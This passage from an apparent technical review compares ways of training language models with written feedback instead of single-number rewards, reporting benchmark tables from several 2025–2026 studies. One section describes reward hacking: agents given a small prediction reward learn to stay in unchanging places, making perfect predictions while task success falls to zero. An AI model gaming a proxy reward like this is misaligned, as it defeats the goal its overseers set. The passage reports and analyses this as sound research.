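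| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
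| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat both kinds of GRPO in every row. They also beat Feedback Descent, which rewrites the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. On Knights and Knaves, where the model must work out who is lying, the gains over one-attempt GRPO are 43 and 51 percentage points. In mathematics, they range from about 2 to 8 points. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a 3-point difference there is about one problem.

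The puzzles suit this kind of training. A program generated the training and test puzzles in the same way, so advice on one carries over easily to the next. The critic could also reveal much of the answer. In Shortest Path, the model has to find a route through a small grid, and ordinary GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" regardless of the grid. One critique from the larger model listed the correct route cell by cell, which is information a reward of zero doesn't contain.

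Some of the gain may therefore come from having a teacher with almost thirty times as many parameters. The experiments didn't include a model trained directly on the larger model's solutions, so it's hard to know whether critiques taught more than those solutions would have.

To test whether the wording of the critique mattered for revision training, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with just a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Revision training then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. For GRPO with two attempts, the change made little difference to the first attempt on Knights and Knaves. This is expected, because the critique has little effect on the first attempt there without revision training.

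They didn't run this control for critique prediction, which scored highest on all three puzzles. The control would have been useful because they prompted the critic to end every critique by stating whether the answer was correct. A model that learns to predict the critique also learns to predict this verdict, which may account for some of its improvement.

### Predicting what the environment returns

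Agents get a supply of text to predict without any critic. When a language model works in a computer terminal, the terminal responds to each command with file listings, error messages or test results. Ordinary GRPO gives these to the agent as context for its next command but doesn't train the agent to predict them. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add a loss for predicting them:

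$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{output}}.$$

The model already computes these predictions when GRPO processes the run, so the method needs no extra samples and very little extra computation. Failed runs contribute as much as successful ones, which matters because often fewer than 15% of the 8-billion-parameter model's runs succeeded.

On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, ECHO raised that model's success rate from 2.70% with GRPO to 5.17%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 5.17% to 10.79%. With five attempts per task, the first model went from 12 successes to 23 out of 445 attempts, and the second from 23 to 48. A third model, which had already imitated about 15,000 expert runs, gained one success. The evidence is stronger on 100 easier tasks, where all three models improved by 5 to 10 points.

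ECHO's models also became better at predicting the terminal's output in runs by a different, larger model, while GRPO alone barely changed this ability. So the auxiliary loss taught them how terminals behave, but this result doesn't show whether that knowledge made them better agents.

Training worked when the loss weight $\lambda$ was between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.1, performance stopped improving or declined, and at 0.2, training could collapse into runs whose output was easy to predict but useless. An auxiliary loss can therefore change what an agent does, even though it never rewards an action.

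Other researchers have tried to choose more carefully which text the model learns to predict. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains on the environment's responses at only some of the agent's steps. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the agent's next response to decide which parts of an observation to predict. This selection is worthwhile only if the content of the predicted text matters.

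### A small reward that takes over training

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) compares giving agents the same prediction signal as a reward and through an auxiliary loss. The study lists 74 training runs, three of them unfinished. Wang, an independent researcher, registered predictions about runs before they had finished. Most of the runs used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks in up to 50 steps.

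At each step, the agent predicts a few features of what it will observe next, such as its location and whether any objects are visible. A program checks the prediction and gives it an accuracy $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. In the reward version, the agent receives

$$r_t = \lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

Over a whole episode, the prediction rewards add up to at most 0.1, while completing the task earns 10, so they seem too small to do any harm.

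Group normalisation removes this safeguard when every run in a group fails. All the runs then have the same task reward, and only their prediction rewards differ. If $s_i$ is the sum of the accuracy changes in run $i$, and $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda\bar s}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

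The coefficient $\lambda$ cancels, so four failed runs with prediction-reward sums of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 0.001. The group would have had no effect on the policy without the prediction reward, but now it pushes the policy as strongly as any other group, towards better predictions instead of success at the task.

Wang's software normalises over all the steps in a group instead of over whole runs, which allows even larger advantages. The measured advantages reached 5 to 9. A small penalty for invalid commands also adds to the spread, so the cancellation is exact only when the prediction rewards dominate. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 left the advantages about the same size, and training still collapsed.

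A policy can make its predictions more accurate by going where nothing changes. It then fails more often, which produces more groups where only prediction counts. By step 85, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's success had fallen to zero and its predictions had become perfect. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited 1.25 locations per episode on average, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one. Wang's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't simply stay in a dark room.

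Using more samples per group didn't prevent the collapse, and removing the division by the standard deviation afterwards didn't reverse it. Leaving the division out from the start did prevent it, and the agent then succeeded in 52.9% of test games. An agent trained the same way but without the prediction reward succeeded in 57.9%, so the prediction reward didn't help even when training didn't collapse.

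### The same signal as a loss

In the auxiliary-loss version, the agent learns to predict the correct description of the next observation but gets no reward for correct predictions. The loss doesn't pass through group normalisation, so its weight doesn't cancel. Wang also trained agents on placebo targets, which kept the extra loss but removed the useful content. The next table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates in 140 test games. A seed is the number that starts the software's random choices, and a dash means Wang didn't report this test for that seed.

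| Target of the auxiliary loss | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 42.9% | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Correct descriptions | 68.6% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Correct descriptions, shuffled between steps | 81.4% | 67.9% | – |
| Random words in the same format | 87.1% | – | – |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% | – | – |

The three placebos averaged 78.8% at seed 0, compared with 68.6% for the correct descriptions. At seed 42, the one placebo that Wang tested also scored higher than the correct descriptions. The improvement seems to come from predicting text, regardless of its content.

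Two further controls rule out the simplest explanations. Training twice on the same data without an auxiliary loss gave 48.6%, so extra computation isn't enough. Replacing the auxiliary gradient with random noise of matching structure also gave no benefit. Wang concludes that the loss acts as a regulariser, meaning that it steadies training without teaching the agent about its environment. How predicting random words steadies training remains unclear.

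The safer reading of these numbers is that correct descriptions had no measurable advantage over placebos, rather than that placebos work better. Each number has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 8 points, and results vary a lot between seeds. In a rougher measurement during training at seed 96, shuffled descriptions scored 48.9%, correct ones 50.0% and no auxiliary loss 51.6%. The auxiliary loss also isn't always useful. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, two seeds with correct descriptions reached 63.0% and 46.0%, compared with 60.0% without them.

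With an 8-billion-parameter model, the outcome depended heavily on the seed. One run with correct descriptions succeeded in 85.0% of games, compared with 45.0% without an auxiliary loss. The other two ended at zero, one of them after reaching 71.9% at step 40. When the weight of the loss was halved, the seed that had failed earliest no longer failed, and a run with shuffled descriptions reached 79.3%.

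Correct content may therefore be riskier at this size, but the evidence is thin. Even if every kind of target made two runs in three fail, there would be a one-in-nine chance that neither the half-weight run nor the shuffled run would fail. The cancelled coefficient can't explain this failure, because no prediction reward was involved.

### Would scrambled critiques work as well?

Wang's results cast doubt on any explanation of an auxiliary loss that rests only on better scores, because even a large gain doesn't prove that a model has learned from the content. Critique prediction raised accuracy on Knights and Knaves from 37.3% to 88.0%, but random words raised success in ALFWorld from 42.9% to 87.1%.

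There are good reasons to expect critiques to differ from Wang's targets, which describe a few coarse features of something the agent is about to see anyway. A critique can explain an error or even contain the solution, and the model won't have it at test time. Song and colleagues' puzzles also take a single answer, whereas an ALFWorld agent may need dozens of actions, so what stabilizes training in one setting may not matter in the other.

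Some evidence shows that a critique's content matters when the model reads it. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher in self-distillation either a reference solution or a critique that followed the student's reasoning step by step. Accuracy was 5.27 points higher with the critique than with the solution, and 16.11 points higher than with GRPO. The correct-or-incorrect control in revision training also supports this. But in both experiments the critique changes a prompt and the model then learns from its own improved predictions or answers, so neither tests what a model gains by predicting the critique.

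The closest evidence comes from self-critique. After training on critique prediction, Song and colleagues' model could critique its own answers at test time and use the critiques to revise them. This improved accuracy over several rounds before levelling off, and on mathematics it worked better than training the model's self-critiques with rewards alone. A model that had learned only the style of a critique probably wouldn't benefit as much, so this one did learn something from the content, though this doesn't show that the same knowledge improved its first attempts. Song and colleagues' ICML summary describes the method as sharpening the model's "internal error awareness". That is plausible, but their comparison with GRPO doesn't distinguish this effect from regularisation.

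The direct test would be to train the model on scrambled critiques. Song and colleagues' February 2026 paper doesn't include this test, and nobody else appears to have published one for critique prediction. Several kinds of scrambling would be useful because each removes something different from the critiques.

| What the model learns to predict | If it works as well as the real critique |
|---|---|
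| A critique of another answer to the same question | Facts about the question help, and finding the fault in this particular answer doesn't |
| A critique of an answer to a different question | General advice or the style of a critique is enough |
| Only "correct" or "incorrect" | The verdict is enough, and the explanation adds nothing |
| Random words of the same length | The loss works as a regulariser |

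In the mould example, the first kind of scrambling would give W the critique of X. The model would still learn that mould comes from damp air, but it would learn to make that point about an answer that hadn't got the cause wrong. If real critiques worked clearly better, the model would be benefiting from having its own mistakes pointed out.

The comparison would have to control the size of the updates as well as the targets. Shrivastava and colleagues observed that the loss on terminal output falls quickly as the model learns to predict it, which weakens its influence. Random words never become predictable in the same way, so with the same $\lambda$ they may keep producing large gradients long after those from a real critique have shrunk. The comparison could correct for this by matching the size of the auxiliary gradients throughout training or by tuning $\lambda$ separately for each target.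 It would also need more than one seed, since Wang's 8-billion-parameter runs ranged from 0% to 85% when only the seed changed.

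## Can training do without the number?

An auxiliary loss adds the feedback text to an update that still contains a reward. Other methods remove the reward and put the feedback in the policy's prompt, give it to a teacher model that trains the policy, or use it to edit a prompt or a molecule without changing the model's weights. Each of these methods reintroduces a ranking of better and worse answers at some point.

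### Asking for good feedback

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback-conditional policy, a model trained to write an answer given both the question and the feedback that the answer received. After training, the user puts favourable feedback in the prompt, such as "correct and clear", and the model writes the kind of answer that tends to receive it.

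*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) did the same with numbers. A model can learn even from a poor attempt when the score is part of the input, because the attempt is a correct example of how to get a low score.

In the first stage, the original model writes several answers to each question and a judge comments on some of them. Training then maximises

$$\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, c_i),$$

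where $c_i$ is the comment on answer $y_i$. A model that learned this perfectly would follow Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, y),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $P(c \mid x,y)$ is the chance that the judge gives comment $c$ to answer $y$.

Suppose the judge's comments on the mould answers list which criteria each one meets. Asking for "accurate and safe" then selects W, "complete and safe" selects X, and "accurate and complete" selects Y, which suggests using bleach in a closed room. Asking for all three selects nothing, because no answer received that comment. Luo and colleagues expect the model's knowledge of language to fill such gaps, just as an image generator trained on pictures of bananas on tables and men on surfboards can draw a surfing banana.

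In the second stage, the model answers with favourable feedback in its prompt, and the judge comments on the new answers. Each answer then becomes a training example for the comment it actually received. If the prompt asked for "correct and clear" and the judge found the answer muddled, the model learns that this is what a muddled answer looks like. The update is

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, c_i).$$

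Luo and colleagues describe this as a policy gradient in which every advantage is 1. The comment still affects the update, because it is now inside the score vector.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained with comments from GPT-5-nano as the judge. For comparison, GRPO used scores from the same judge. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
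|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The new method roughly matches the best GRPO run in each column. Its 0.3-point lead in mathematics is small compared with the effect of changing the number of questions per round, which moved its own average from 35.3% to 38.7%.

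The comment in the prompt clearly affects the policy's answers. After the first stage, the policy solved 68.5% of MATH500 problems when the prompt contained entirely positive feedback and 17.1% when it contained entirely negative feedback. A comment that mentioned unnecessary code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%.

### The reward behind the request

Luo and colleagues present their method as an alternative to the reward hypothesis, the view that maximising one number can express any goal. But they also prove that the ideal policy for a favourable comment $c^+$ maximises

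$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(c^+ \mid x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0).$$

This is ordinary reward maximisation with a KL penalty, where the reward is the log-probability that the judge would give the requested comment. Every answer therefore gets a number for each request. The practical difference from a weighted sum is that a user can change the request after training, whereas a developer has to fix the weights beforehand.

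Someone still has to choose the request. In these experiments, the researchers drew it from a pool of favourable comments, which they selected using the judge's scores from 0 to 10. They also filtered the first-stage data by correctness, dropping questions whose eight answers were all right or all wrong and keeping one right and one wrong answer to each of the others. The paper says the method needs no scalar conversion or data filtering, which is true of the training formula but not of the whole procedure.

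Badly chosen comments can disrupt training. When the pool included comments that praised conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, the judge approved them, and the next update shortened them further. Removing every comment about length fixed this.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what such a request can guarantee. He studies policies that imitate only successful attempts, and proves that doing this exactly can't lower the success rate. For a single decision, if $q(y)$ is the success rate of answer $y$ and $\bar q$ is the policy's average, the new average is

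$$\bar q\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\bar q^{\,2}}\right).$$

The gain can be tiny. If a policy chooses equally often between two options with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, one round of imitation raises its average success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better option.

The guarantee also covers only the event that defines success. If the four mould answers are equally likely and the request is for a "safe" one, W, X and Z each rise to a probability of one third. The share of safe answers goes from 75% to 100%, but the share of accurate ones falls from 50% to 33%, and the advice to paint over the mould becomes more common. Russo similarly warns that defining success by a convenient threshold can speed up improvement while moving the policy away from the true objective.

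Luo and colleagues deliberately kept the comments in their experiments vague. They told the judge to summarise each answer using only adjectives and adverbs, and not to mention where it went wrong. The results therefore show that a general verdict in words can replace a score, but the experiments didn't test whether the policy could use a critique such as "Don't include n". Hübotter and colleagues make the related objection that such a policy treats feedback as a goal, rather than using it, as SDPO does, to work out which parts of a failed attempt to change.

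This method seems to work better with vague comments than critique prediction does. When Luo and colleagues trained the model only to predict the comments, without a reward, its average math score fell from 27.0% to 9.1%.

### Lessons instead of grades

*LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns the judge's assessment into general advice. The judge, which the paper calls a coach, compares an answer with a rubric and then writes a lesson for similar future tasks. For Y, the lesson might be to put safety precautions before any step that involves chemicals. For X, it might be to check the cause of a problem before explaining how to prevent it.

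The lesson then goes into a teacher's prompt, as the feedback does in SDPO. If $e$ is the lesson and $\pi_T$ the teacher, usually a frozen copy of the original policy, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

over the policy's own answers. After training, the policy works without the coach or the lessons. W, X and Y would receive different lessons, which breaks their tie.

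The researchers trained two models on 7,500 requests from real users, for which no checker could supply a correct answer. They compared training with lessons to GRPO training on a grade from 1 to 10. Both methods used the same rubrics, and the same model served as judge and coach. The table shows the results when that model was the original version of the policy being trained.

| Test | Qwen3-8B: before | Grades | Lessons | OLMo-3-7B: before | Grades | Lessons |
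|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (unseen requests) | 78.1 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 34.5 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 45.9 | 50.8 |
| WildBench | 17.6 | 18.4 | 21.8 | 39.0 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| ArenaHard | 29.1 | 30.5 | 31.0 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 26.2 |
| Creative writing | 73.8 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

With GPT-4o as judge and coach, lessons did better than grades in nine of ten comparisons. They raised scores less than grades did on the training requests, but more on new requests. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy learned less about getting high scores from its judge. GPT-4o gave all the scores and also wrote the rubrics.

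No grade or comparison enters the update, but the procedure still uses numbers elsewhere. The coach is told to give a grade before the lesson, though the software discards the grade. The reported results are averages over each run's three best checkpoints, which are chosen by score.

### Does the lesson need to be about the answer?

Ye and colleagues calculate that a grade from 1 to 10 can carry at most 3.3 bits, while a lesson of 1,024 tokens could carry 17,600 bits. They add that the larger figure is the text's capacity and doesn't measure how much useful guidance the text contains. A smaller experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter coach, is more informative. The last column shows results on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, a skill this training did not aim to improve.

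| Training | WildChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| GRPO with grades | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Teacher reads one of nine stock directions, or none | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| Teacher reads only the rubric | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| Teacher reads the judge's full assessment | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| Teacher reads the lesson | 68.6 | 68.8 |

A stock instruction, such as "improve factual accuracy", carries no more bits than a grade, but it helped less. So the number of bits alone doesn't explain the results.

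The rubric row is the most surprising because the rubric contains no feedback on the policy's answer, yet giving it to the teacher produced 3.3 of the 3.8 points that lessons added on WildChat. Most of the improvement on that test therefore seems to come from telling the teacher what a good answer contains. The lesson's benefit is clearer on IFEval, where the rubric and the full assessment both made the policy worse. Ye and colleagues suggest that text about evaluation makes the teacher write more like a critic than someone solving the task, and that the policy copies this.

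Updating the teacher after each pass through the data raised Qwen3-8B's WildChat score from 80.0 to 80.7, but lowered its IFEval accuracy from 83.1% to 74.9%. Mixing in general prompts, for which the original model served as the teacher, brought IFEval accuracy back up to 79.9%.

### Good answers with the same grade

Ye and colleagues argue that lessons preserve distinctions among good answers that receive the same grade. A judge may give eight answers a 9 and still prefer some of them to others.

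They illustrate this with a toy policy that chooses one of 200 tokens. The target is a smooth distribution with two peaks. One version of the policy receives a reward rounded to five levels, with a KL penalty that pulls it towards choosing all tokens equally often. It learns a staircase, in which all tokens with the top reward are equally likely. Another version learns directly from the target distribution and recovers its smooth shape.

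The staircase comes from the rounding, however, and would disappear with a finer reward. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal policy gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. An unrounded reward of $r = \beta \log p^*$ would therefore reproduce the target $p^*$ exactly, with one number per token. The comparison also assumes that a lesson conveys the whole target, which no real lesson does. Ye and colleagues say that the example doesn't prove a limit on all scalar rewards.

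Real judges round their grades, so the problem occurs in practice, though finer grades could reduce it. The main experiments measure average quality, not how training treats answers with equal grades, so they don't show whether lessons solve the problem.

### Improving a text and leaving the model alone

Feedback Descent, a method from Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, doesn't train the model at all. It improves a piece of text, which can be a prompt, the code for a drawing or the written formula of a molecule. The method repeats four steps:

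1. A language model reads the best version so far, along with the feedback collected in earlier rounds, and proposes a new version.
2. An evaluator compares the two versions and explains its preference.
3. The new version replaces the old one only if the evaluator prefers it.
4. The explanation joins the collected feedback, whichever version won.

The explanation is used to revise the text, and the comparison then determines which version is kept. Without the comparison, a misleading explanation could make the text worse, and the next round would start from the worse version.

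In the search for drug molecules, the comparison rests on a single number. A docking program estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, and a second measure, between 0 and 1, rates how much it resembles a usable drug. The score is

$$\text{binding strength} - 10 \times (1 - \text{drug-likeness}).$$

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares two candidate drug molecules. The first has a binding strength of 6.8 and a drug-likeness of 0.824, which gives an overall score of 5.04. The second binds more strongly, at 7.1, but its drug-likeness is only 0.714, so its overall score is lower, at 4.24. The written feedback adds that the first molecule binds weakly because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that the second has. A chemist who read this would try adding one to the first molecule, but wouldn't know to do so from the two overall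 scores alone.

Across six proteins, the best molecules from Feedback Descent scored 9.91 on average. REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method for designing molecules, reached 8.90, and the best molecules in a database of 260,000 averaged 9.89. According to Stanford AI Lab, Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer docking calls than REINVENT. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using words instead of numbers, because the language model also had knowledge of chemistry and received information about the protein and similar known compounds.

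Lee and colleagues tested the role of the feedback separately.

| Feedback given to the language model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full explanations | 9.91 |
| Only which molecule won | 8.17 |
| None | 8.13 |
| Explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

The content matters in this scrambling test, a kind of test that critique prediction still lacks. Full explanations beat the bare preference on all six proteins, although nearly half of the total difference comes from one protein. The bare preference was hardly better than no feedback, so the ranking preserves earlier gains but does little to help the editor find new ones.

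When used to edit prompts for Qwen3-8B, Feedback Descent averaged 62.4 on four tasks, compared with 51.1 for GRPO and 61.3 for GEPA, which also rewrites prompts. Feedback Descent used accuracy on a validation set to choose which prompt to keep. Text editing doesn't always beat weight training, though. On Song and colleagues' reasoning puzzles, both of their weight-training methods did better than Feedback Descent.

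All of this improvement is in the text, and the model that wrote it hasn't changed. A better prompt therefore helps only when someone uses it, and a molecule designed for one protein does nothing for the next. The model also can't forget anything, and a person can read what the search produced. Stanford AI Lab sees text as a promising place for an AI system to accumulate what it learns, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much text can hold.

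### The price of dropping the reward

These methods depend on how well models write and read feedback. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured this in FrozenLake, a text game whose rules the player has to discover. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model won 7.4% of games unaided and 23.4% after a lesson from an untrained coach. It did better, at 36.5%, when it reread its own first attempt instead. With a trained coach, it won 65.4%.

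The researchers trained that coach with GRPO. It wrote eight lessons about the same attempt, and each lesson earned 1 if the player then won and 0 if it didn't. The player's weights never changed. Training still used a number, but to update the coach instead of the player, and GRPO treated each lesson as one sample with one advantage.

Bad feedback is also harder to catch without a reward. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained to use critiques may follow wrong ones. With a reliable checker, an answer that followed a wrong critique would get a low reward. But in Ye and colleagues' method, the policy moves towards whatever the teacher predicts when given the lesson, even if the lesson is wrong. Their loss also compares policy and teacher in the same direction as SDPO's, so it is also subject to Agrawal and colleagues' example of a better teacher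 making the student worse.

Keeping a ranking in the loss doesn't always improve results. In *Learning from Failures*, Sarangi and Sinha (2026) compare training that only imitates successes with training on a combined loss, which also makes successes more likely than failures by a set margin. For tasks with a single decision, they prove that the combined loss does at least as well as imitation alone if the margin and the weight on imitation are large enough. It can do worse if the margin is too small. For tasks with several decisions, they construct a case in which imitation alone does better whatever the settings.

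The evidence for training without a reward comes from small models. Luo and colleagues trained one model with 7 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion. These methods may improve with model size, as SDPO did, but neither group tested this.

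## What about human values cannot pass through a single number?

The reward function can change during training even if each sample receives only one number. A developer can recompute the relative weights of the objectives after every batch, and the update will still multiply each score vector by a single coefficient. Many objections to scalar rewards apply only to a reward function fixed in advance.

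### Weights that change during training

Let $J_k$ be the policy's average reward on objective $k$. Training on a weighted sum of rewards maximises a weighted sum of these averages. Suppose the developer wants to maximise some other smooth function of them, $u(J_1, \dots, J_K)$. With $s(y)$ as the score vector of answer $y$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta u = \sum_k \frac{\partial u}{\partial J_k}\,\nabla_\theta J_k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_k w_k\, r_k(y)\Big)\, s(y)\Big], \qquad w_k = \frac{\partial u}{\partial J_k}.$$

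The inner bracket is one number per sample, and subtracting its average turns it into an advantage. The weights are the partial derivatives of $u$ at the policy's current averages, so they change as the policy changes.

For example, $u = \log J_1 + \log J_2$ gives the objectives weights of $1/J_1$ and $1/J_2$, which favours whichever has the lower average. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are 1.25 and 5, so a gain on the second objective counts four times as much as an equal gain on the first. Once the second average reaches 0.5, its weight falls to 2. The algorithm has to estimate the averages from samples. A handful of answers gives a poor estimate of $1/J$, but more samples reduce the error.

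Constraints work in a similar way. Suppose at least 95% of the mould answers must pass on safety, and within this limit the developer wants as much accuracy and completeness as possible. The reward is then accuracy plus completeness plus $\mu$ times safety, where the multiplier $\mu$ starts at zero and changes after every step:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \beta\,(0.95 - J_{\text{safety}})\big).$$

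At first Y, the answer with bleach in a closed room, has the highest reward. If 75% of answers are safe and $\beta$ is 0.5, $\mu$ rises by 0.1 per step. After ten steps at that rate, W, X and Y have equal rewards, and after one more, Y has a lower reward than the other two. This constraint applies to the average, so it allows one unsafe answer in twenty, whereas a gate penalises every unsafe answer.

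### A mixture or a compromise

Suppose the people who ask about bathroom mould are either renters, who need to know how to get a landlord to fix the damp, or owners, who have to fix it themselves. The question doesn't show which group the person belongs to. The policy can write an answer worth 1 to renters and 0 to owners, one worth 0 to renters and 1 to owners, or a compromise worth 0.4 to each. A developer who wants to help the worse-off group could measure success in two ways.

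| Policy | Renters' average | Owners' average | Lower of the two averages | Average of each answer's lower reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the renters' answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half renters' answers, half owners' | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always the compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The even mixture wins if the developer averages each group's rewards before comparing the groups, but the compromise wins if the developer takes the lower reward for each answer and then averages.

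A single number per sample can serve either goal. To favor the compromise, the judge gives each answer the smaller of its two values, and this reward never needs to change. To favor the mixture, the weights on the two groups' rewards must change during training. If 70% of the answers are for renters and the rest for owners, only the owners' reward counts, so the owners' answer gets an advantage of +0.7 and the renters' answer gets −0.3. Once the owners' answer becomes more common, the weight switches to the renters' reward, which keeps the policy near an even split. A smoother rule makes each weight proportional to $e^{-\tau J_k}$. With $\tau = 5$, it would give the owners 88% of the weight at the 70–30 split.

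A fixed weighted sum can't favour either the compromise or an even split between the one-sided answers. It gives the compromise a score of $0.4(w_1 + w_2)$, which is always less than the larger weight, so a one-sided answer scores higher. With equal weights, every mixture of the one-sided answers has the same average, so the even split has no advantage.

The right goal depends on how people use the answers. If each answer goes to one person, who can ask again, the mixture may serve people better. If the answer is a notice for everyone in a building, only the compromise is useful to both groups.

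### The reward hypothesis

Researchers have argued for two decades about how much a single reward can express. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues quote in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected total of one scalar signal. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the bolder claim that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods with several separate objectives as solutions to special cases.

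Vamplew and colleagues dispute this in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accept that reward matters but reject the assumption that it should be a single number. The example of renters and owners supports their case against a fixed weighted combination, but not against one number per sample, since a moving weight solved the problem.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proves that there are some tasks no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a task is expressible and, if it is, construct a reward for it.

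A spelling rule shows how such a failure arises. Suppose an answer contains the words "colour" and "grey", and either British or American spelling is fine as long as the answer doesn't mix them. A judge rewards each word without seeing the other, giving $b_1$ or $a_1$ for a British or American first word and $b_2$ or $a_2$ for the second. The two consistent answers earn $b_1 + b_2$ and $a_1 + a_2$, and the two mixed ones earn $b_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 + b_2$. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the consistent answers can't both score higher than the mixed ones. A judge who reads the whole answer before rewarding it, as is usually done for language models, avoids this problem.

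Consistency between answers is harder to capture in a single number. Thousands of users may send the same borderline request. A developer might accept a policy that always helps or one that always refuses, but object to one that decides at random, because it treats like cases differently. If the policy helps with probability $p$, its average under a fixed reward is $p\,r_{\text{help}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{refuse}}$. Always helping and always refusing score equally only if the two rewards are equal, and then deciding at random scores just as well.

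The function $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ expresses the developer's preference, since it is highest when the policy always does the same thing. Its gradient gives "help" a reward of $2p$ and "refuse" a reward of $2(1-p)$. At $p = 0.7$ these rewards are 1.4 and 0.6, and the average reward is 1.16. The advantages are therefore +0.24 and −0.56, so the policy moves towards always helping.

The same calculation works for any smooth function $F$ of the probabilities that a policy gives to its possible answers:

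$$\nabla_\theta F = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, s(y).$$

Each sample's coefficient is a partial derivative, which is a single number. So in principle, any goal that depends smoothly on how often the policy produces each answer can pass through the bottleneck. But that number may depend on everything else the policy does, so a judge who sees only one answer can't calculate it.

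In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that scalar Markov rewards can't express most problems with several objectives, most problems that involve attitudes to risk, and most "modal" problems, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a requirement that an agent always be able to undo its actions is modal. They also outline special algorithms for some of these problems. Their theorems limit what a developer can write down as a fixed reward, but they don't apply to an algorithm that recalculates its coefficients.

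A penalty on risk illustrates the difference. If $\bar R$ is the policy's average reward, maximising $\bar R$ minus $\lambda$ times the variance gives a sample with reward $R$ the coefficient

$$R - \lambda\,(R^2 - 2\bar R R).$$

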